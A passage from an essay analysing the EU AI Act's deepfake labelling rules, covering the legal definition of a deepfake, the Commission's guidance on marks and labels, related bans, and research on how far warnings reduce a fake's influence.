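AI companies must also make detection available to anyone who comes across the content. The law requires people to receive information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when people are willing to verify where a file came from and open a detection tool, so someone who doesn't want to check will learn nothing from the marks. Visible labels on deepfakes, by contrast, must be noticeable without any tool.

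#### Responsibility

Article 50 also gives people who publish AI content a reason to take care, because a campaign can be fined for publishing an unlabelled deepfake even if no voter believes it. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and a person or organisation accepts editorial responsibility. The Commission asks that contact details for whoever accepts that responsibility be easy to find.

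Readers seem to think this way too. In Altay and Gilardi's study, an AI label did not lower readers' belief in headlines when they knew a human was in charge.

The rules assign responsibility but don't always reveal who made something. Machine-readable marks show how a file was made, and the Commission tells AI companies not to process information about the creator when marking files. This protects privacy, but it also means that a watermark on an anonymous fake won't identify its author.

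#### When lawmakers don't rely on labels

European lawmakers treat some fabricated images as harmful even when people are told they are fake. The regulation that created the grace period also bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also bans systems that predictably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

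A label saying "made with AI" under an intimate picture would do little for the woman in it, even if every viewer believed the label. The European Union describes such material as sexual violence that harms victims' dignity and private life. The Commission stresses that labelling an illegal image doesn't make it legal. Lawmakers recognised that these images can do serious damage even when viewers know they are fake, but treated political deepfakes mainly as a problem of deception.

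### Fabrications that fool nobody

Under the AI Act, a picture counts as a deepfake only if it resembles an existing person, thing, place or event and would "falsely appear" to somebody to be "authentic or truthful". A picture that would fool nobody therefore needs no visible label. The Commission's examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese in an advert. Companies that provide image generators must still add hidden marks to such pictures, because the marking duty isn't limited to deepfakes.

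The definition is broader than it might seem. "Existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so the girl in the boat counts even though she never existed. The picture's maker need not have meant to deceive anyone. It can be enough that the picture would fool only part of the audience its maker could foresee, such as children or older people who know little about AI.

A picture can meet the definition of a deepfake even when the people sharing it know it is fake. Kremer's followers might include a hundred people who treat the girl as a symbol and one who believes she is real and wants to send her a blanket. That one person can be enough to make the picture a deepfake. The definition also covers images defended as "fake but accurate", because it applies to anything that falsely appears authentic *or* truthful. An image that conveys something true about a flood can still falsely appear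 to be a photograph.

European rules still require makers of obvious satire to disclose that they used AI, but let them do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Citizens for Sanity advert in which James Talarico sings in a dress would have a fair claim to this leniency. Ken Paxton's advert, which delivers reworked remarks realistically, would have a much weaker claim.

If a European ministry used AI to add tears to a photograph of an arrest, as in the White House picture, it would have to show that the satire was *evident* to viewers, and calling the picture a meme wouldn't be enough. The Commission excludes anything whose nature is unclear, and the stricter rule applies to content that is both informative and creative.

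The legal definition leaves out harm that doesn't depend on fooling anyone. *Drowning in AI Slop* describes many posts that didn't meet the definition but could still do damage, such as clearly stylised pictures of politicians. A cruel cartoon-like image can deepen hostility, or amuse people who already dislike its target, without giving anyone a false belief. Hand-drawn cartoons can do the same, and most democracies wouldn't want a regulator to put warnings on them.

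Lawmakers therefore have a reason to require visible labels only on deceptive content, even if they accept that harmless-looking or absurd fakes can influence people. But this limit makes labels a poor answer to Kremer's kind of endorsement. The law requires a label because somebody might mistake the picture for a photograph, and it provides no further measure for viewers who know it isn't one and like it anyway.

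### Does policy rest on a false picture of audiences?

Clark and Lewandowsky think that rules like Article 50 depend on the often unstated assumption that transparency "enables people to dismiss or disregard information, should it be in their interest". They distinguish two ways a deepfake can influence someone. The viewer might not realise that it is fake, or might know and be influenced anyway. A label can deal with the first problem, but it deals with the second only if the assumption is true.

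The case against the rules can be laid out like this:

1. Labelling rules are meant to reduce misinformation and manipulation.
2. A label does this only if people who learn that something is fake stop relying on it.
3. Many people don't stop.
4. So the rules will achieve less than their authors hope.

The third step doesn't distinguish people who can't set a fake aside from people who don't want to. The words "should it be in their interest" show that Clark and Lewandowsky's sentence is about ability, as with someone who wants to judge a politician fairly but can't disregard a fabricated confession. Their experiments give this worry some support, because the deepfake influenced even participants who said they believed the warning, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the framing of the task was responsible.

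There is better evidence that some people don't want to set a fake aside. The Biden voter who defended a false claim about vaccines knew it was false. But this case doesn't contradict the assumption as Clark and Lewandowsky state it, because people who are given the means to disregard something may still choose not to.

The Commission claims only that information will help people make informed decisions. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency is not enough to eliminate a deepfake's influence, but one can accept that and still support all of Article 50. A more damaging criticism is that the Commission does not estimate how much labels will help in its statement of aims, so a rule that prevents a fiftieth of the harm would satisfy the wording as well as one that prevents half.

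#### Small effects can add up

Defenders of the rules can reply that an imperfect measure can still be worth having. In the second bribery experiment, the specific warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's influence on judgements of guilt. A similar effect on a video with millions of viewers would prevent many unfair judgements.

The benefit of labelling across a whole platform is the product of three numbers: the share of deepfakes that are labelled, the share of viewers who notice the label, and how much the label reduces a deepfake's influence on those viewers. The audit suggests 33% for the first, and the bribery experiment suggests 60% for the third. If we assume that half of viewers notice a label, labelling removes 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 10%, of deepfakes' influence.

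| Change | Influence removed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Everyone who notices a label discounts the video completely | 17% |
| Platforms label every deepfake | 30% |

On these figures, patchy labelling reduces the potential benefit more than viewers' resistance to warnings does. The 60% is generous, however, because participants read a prominent warning before watching the video, and a small notice on a busy feed would presumably do less. In the hit-and-run study, the warning removed only about a third of the accusation's effect when the fake witness was introduced as a doctor. With that figure, the total falls to about 5%, and either improvement in the table would raise it to about 17%.

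The sum also leaves out the harm labels can do. They can make people doubt true stories with AI pictures, and can lend some credibility to unlabelled fakes. Even so, critics who point only to how fakes still influence people who have been warned overlook the larger number of viewers who never get a warning.

#### Labels can do other jobs

A second reply is that a label can be worthwhile even if it changes no one's opinion. Shops must list a soup's ingredients, even though most customers never read them, because vegetarians are entitled to know if it contains chicken stock. People may likewise be entitled to know that no camera recorded the scene they are looking at, whatever they then choose to make of it.

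Machine-readable marks can also reduce harm without persuading anyone, if platforms use them to decide what to remove or show to fewer people. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that in Instagram's reported moderation decisions from January 2025 to September 2026, the platform removed or demoted nearly all the content it had tagged as synthetic media. The public records don't show whether marks led to those decisions, but they do show that platforms have options besides informing viewers.

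This reply works well for hidden marks and less well for visible labels. If the aim is moderation, platforms can read a watermark without showing users anything. A right to know means people should be able to find out whether a picture is AI-generated, but it doesn't settle whether a notice on every realistic AI picture is worth the doubt it casts on true stories. The Commission puts deception and misinformation first among its reasons, so it can't justify labels by other aims if they turn out to do little about those two.

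#### Protecting the deceived from the willing

I think the best defence of labelling is that it was meant for people who might be fooled, not for people like Kremer. The legal definition of a deepfake depends on that possibility. A label on the image of the girl and the puppy succeeds if it stops one of Kremer's followers from believing that a real child was lost, even if Kremer herself thinks the label is irrelevant.

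Evidence that committed partisans ignore corrections doesn't show that labels fail, because labels should be judged by their effect on people who would otherwise be taken in. In several experiments, such people believed misleading posts somewhat less when they saw a label, although the Chinese study of health posts suggests that this may not hold everywhere.

The weakness of this defence is that the rules rely on people who know that content is fake to protect those who don't. A person who knows that a picture is fake, and wants others to take it as real, can screenshot it to remove the provenance data and post it without mentioning AI. If they made it as a private individual, European law doesn't require them to label it. The audit found 43 deepfakes on sensitive subjects, and the creator mentioned AI in the caption of only one.
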